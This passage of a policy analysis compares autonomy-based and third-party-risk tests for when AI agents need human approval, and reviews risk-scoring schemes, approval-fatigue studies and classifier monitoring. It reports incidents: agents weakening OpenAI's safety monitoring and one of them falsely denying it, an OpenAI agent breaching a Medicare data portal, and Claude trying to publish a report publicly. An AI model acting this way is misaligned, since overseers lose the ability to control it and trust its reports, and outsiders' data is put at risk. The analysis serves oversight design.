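*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent is able to do, which sets the most autonomy it could have. They then decide how much it may have, considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level of autonomy, the company has to redesign the system. An agent that saves changes to a code archive can work fairly freely because people can restore the earlier version, whereas nobody can undo a bad command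 sent to a chemical plant. The company grants autonomy only after assessing the danger, while an autonomy trigger starts from the agent's autonomy.

These proposals mostly group together harms to the company, its users and outsiders. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* why outsiders need separate attention. Developers have traditionally tried to make an agent reliably pursue one person's goals, but an agent can hurt others by doing so. For example, an agent running an online shop may charge some customers unfairly high prices. Kolt wants agents to serve a wider range of interests, and discusses identifiers and activity logs that would help others trace what an agent did.

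The same problem affects requests for permission, because agents usually ask the user. The shop's owner might be happy to approve the unfair prices.

### Scores that combine the tests

Two scoring schemes from July 2026 combine autonomy with possible harm, but in very different ways. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve points, including autonomy, how far harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A 3 on any point, or level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in the top tier regardless of its average, so the scheme works like an either-or rule with more than a dozen triggers.

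In one example, a decision-support tool that only gives advice scores 17 out of 36 but goes in the top tier because it handles regulated data. A payment agent scores 15 and goes in the middle tier. The payment agent's score looks too low by the scheme's own definitions. Liu and colleagues give it a 1 for authority to act, which means it only reads or advises, although they describe it as executing payments. "Full transaction execution authority" should get a 3, which by itself would put the agent in the top tier.

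Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, multiply impact by autonomy and then add a score for the agent's tools. Their formula, designed for financial institutions, is:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

*I* is the worst financial or operational harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. An agent is in the top tier if *I*, *A* and *T* add up to 28.5 or more, and in the bottom tier if they add up to less than 15.2.

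Take a purchasing agent that finds suppliers, emails them and pays deposits. It can search an internal database (0.5) and the web (1), send emails (5) and make payments (5), so *T* is 11.5. Suppose its impact is 7 and nobody reviews its individual actions, so *A* is 5. Its score is 0.6 × 7 × 5 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 25.6, which is in the middle tier. If the company has a clerk approve every action, *A* falls to 1, the score falls to 8.8 and the agent drops to the bottom tier.

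The clerk's approval cuts the first part of the score by 80%, as if the clerk prevented four-fifths of the harm, even if the clerk reads nothing. An agent with the highest possible impact and the most dangerous tools would score at most 14 if someone approved each action, so it would always fall in the bottom tier. The scheme also lets the business that uses the agent propose the impact score, which a senior risk officer must countersign. The phrase "financial or operational harm" doesn't specify whose harm counts, so the business could leave out losses to its suppliers.

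### When agents ask permission

Agent products increasingly require approval based on what an action could affect. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for scientific work in which an agent can read information and edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, it needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder or to submit a job. Without this rule, an agent could change its own settings and give itself more freedom. Other products let the user approve a whole plan, or allow any action inside an isolated environment.

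Most actions by AI agents seem easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked permission only for irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions. Nearly half of them were also in software engineering, so the irreversible share could be much higher in other fields.

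The model also rated actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Automatic checks on the health of a computer system scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. An autonomy test would put the health checks ahead of the chemical handling for human oversight. However, Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were real and which were simulated.

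Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It doesn't prove that they trust the agent either, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

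Approval requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run.

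Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

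An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%, because people blocked just six commands that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Even so, 13.6% is so far below the 80% reduction in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula that more motivation seems unlikely to make up the difference. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests, but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous actions. The test also covered obvious dangers, whereas *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions.

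In August 2026 Anthropic made this classifier the default for many Claude Code users, and in late October it began extending it to most of its apps. The classifier looks for actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". This is fairly close to a third-party test, though it also protects users from losing their own work. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Three months earlier, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) had described screening requests by risk as an idea no product had adopted.

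People who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

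### Two disclosures from OpenAI

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

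An autonomy test would have required oversight if the agent was choosing its own steps. The result of a third-party test would have depended on how OpenAI measured the risk. If it had considered only the agent's assigned task, it might have concluded that no outsiders were exposed. Considering every system the agent could contact would have brought in the portal and the people whose data the portal held. Even if either test had required oversight, someone would still have had to notice what the agent was doing in time to stop it. A duty to notify outsiders would have helped reduce the delay.

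On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

A narrow third-party test could miss both cases, because weakening a company's monitoring doesn't directly hurt anyone outside it. An autonomy test would be more likely to cover them, as would a third-party test that counted monitoring as protection for the public, much as a lorry's brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver. But ordinary approval would be a weak safeguard, since the agents thought, or acted as if, they already had permission. Putting the monitoring where the agent can't change it would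 be safer. Singapore's technology regulator recommends this for off-switches and other critical safeguards. Independent logs would also let staff check whether an agent's denial is true.

### One agent in three settings

Suppose a company has an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and decides each one itself. The company could use it in three settings. In the first, the agent works in a closed test environment with invented data and no internet connection. In the second, it writes and tests code for the company's product. In the third, it emails suppliers it has never dealt with and pays them deposits.

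| Setting | Who could be harmed | Autonomy test | Third-party test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test environment | No outsiders, if the barriers hold | Oversight | No oversight |
| Company's code | The company, then customers after a release | Oversight | Oversight of releases |
| Email and payments | Anyone the agent contacts or pays | Oversight | Oversight |

The autonomy test gives the same result in all three settings because the agent is equally autonomous in each. That result is too strict for the test environment. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but even they accept that it may be justified where an agent can't affect the outside world.

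In the second setting, most of the agent's changes stay in a private copy of the code, and programmers can reverse them. The danger to customers comes when the company releases the code, so a third-party test would require a person to approve releases but not each edit. An agent can also leave this setting without warning. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped the attempt.

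In the third setting, suppose that 40 of the 1,000 daily actions are messages or payments to new suppliers. Spending ten seconds on each of the 1,000 actions would take a reviewer nearly three hours. Spending three minutes on each of the 40 would take two hours and leave time to check whether the supplier exists and whether the email is honest. The reviewer would also see fewer requests, which matters because Anthropic's testers performed worse as requests accumulated.

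### A divided rule

These examples suggest a rule that none of the works above proposes. What follows is therefore original analysis, not a description of existing policy. The rule divides the duties between the two tests:

- Risk to third parties decides which actions need a person's approval.
- Autonomy decides how much testing and logging the agent needs, and what means people must have to stop it.

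The reason for dividing them is that approval takes human attention and becomes less effective the more often people have to give it. A log can record 1,000 actions as easily as ten, and an off-switch doesn't need anyone to read each request. Both matter more as autonomy rises, because no one has watched each step the agent took.

In the closed test environment, nobody would have to approve anything, but the company would have to test the barriers, keep logs and be able to shut the agent down from outside. In the code base, a person would approve releases and any use of customers' data. In the purchasing job, a person would approve payments and messages to new suppliers, and the company would need a way to freeze the payment account without the agent's cooperation.

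The approval half of the rule follows the priority version of the third-party thesis. The other half, which requires logs and a means of stopping the agent, applies even if no outsider is exposed to risk, so the whole rule covers as many systems as an either-or rule. It is much less burdensome for harmless agents, though, because they need only these lighter duties. Those duties would also have applied to the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring.

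One weakness of the rule is that an agent often can't tell who is behind an email address or web form. It is safest to treat anyone unknown as an outsider, but an agent that fills in hundreds of forms would then ask for hundreds of approvals, and approval fatigue would return. Agents would ask less often if they could read freely and needed approval only before sending something. But reading can also cause harm, for example if an agent opens medical records it has no right to see.

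A second problem is deciding which actions could affect outsiders. If the agent decides, it may misjudge its own effects. A separate classifier is safer but will still make mistakes. The company could have a person check a random sample of the actions that the classifier considered harmless. If 1% of those labels were wrong, a daily sample of 20 would include at least one mistake on nearly one day in five, and the chance of at least one over ten days would be about 87%. These checks could reveal a recurring fault, but usually only after it had harmed someone.

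Agents can also get around a rule about single actions without meaning to. If payments over $100 need approval, an agent could make ten payments of $99. A limit on the total would prevent this. A version of Osogami's cap that counted only messages and payments to outsiders could help with less obvious combinations. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way when a person denies a request, so a refusal has to cover the result as well as the method.

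Some tasks involve too many outsiders for a person to approve each action. A reviewer can't read 10,000 sales emails, but could approve the plan, the wording and the list of recipients. Claude Code users' 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands, though they may reject a plan because it is inefficient rather than dangerous.

The most serious weakness is that the person who approves an action usually works for whoever benefits from it. Approval can catch an agent's mistakes, but it won't stop an owner who wants to send misleading emails. Protecting strangers from the owner requires something outside the company, such as liability, a regulator with access to the logs, or the kind of identifier Kolt discusses, which could help victims find out whose agent contacted them.
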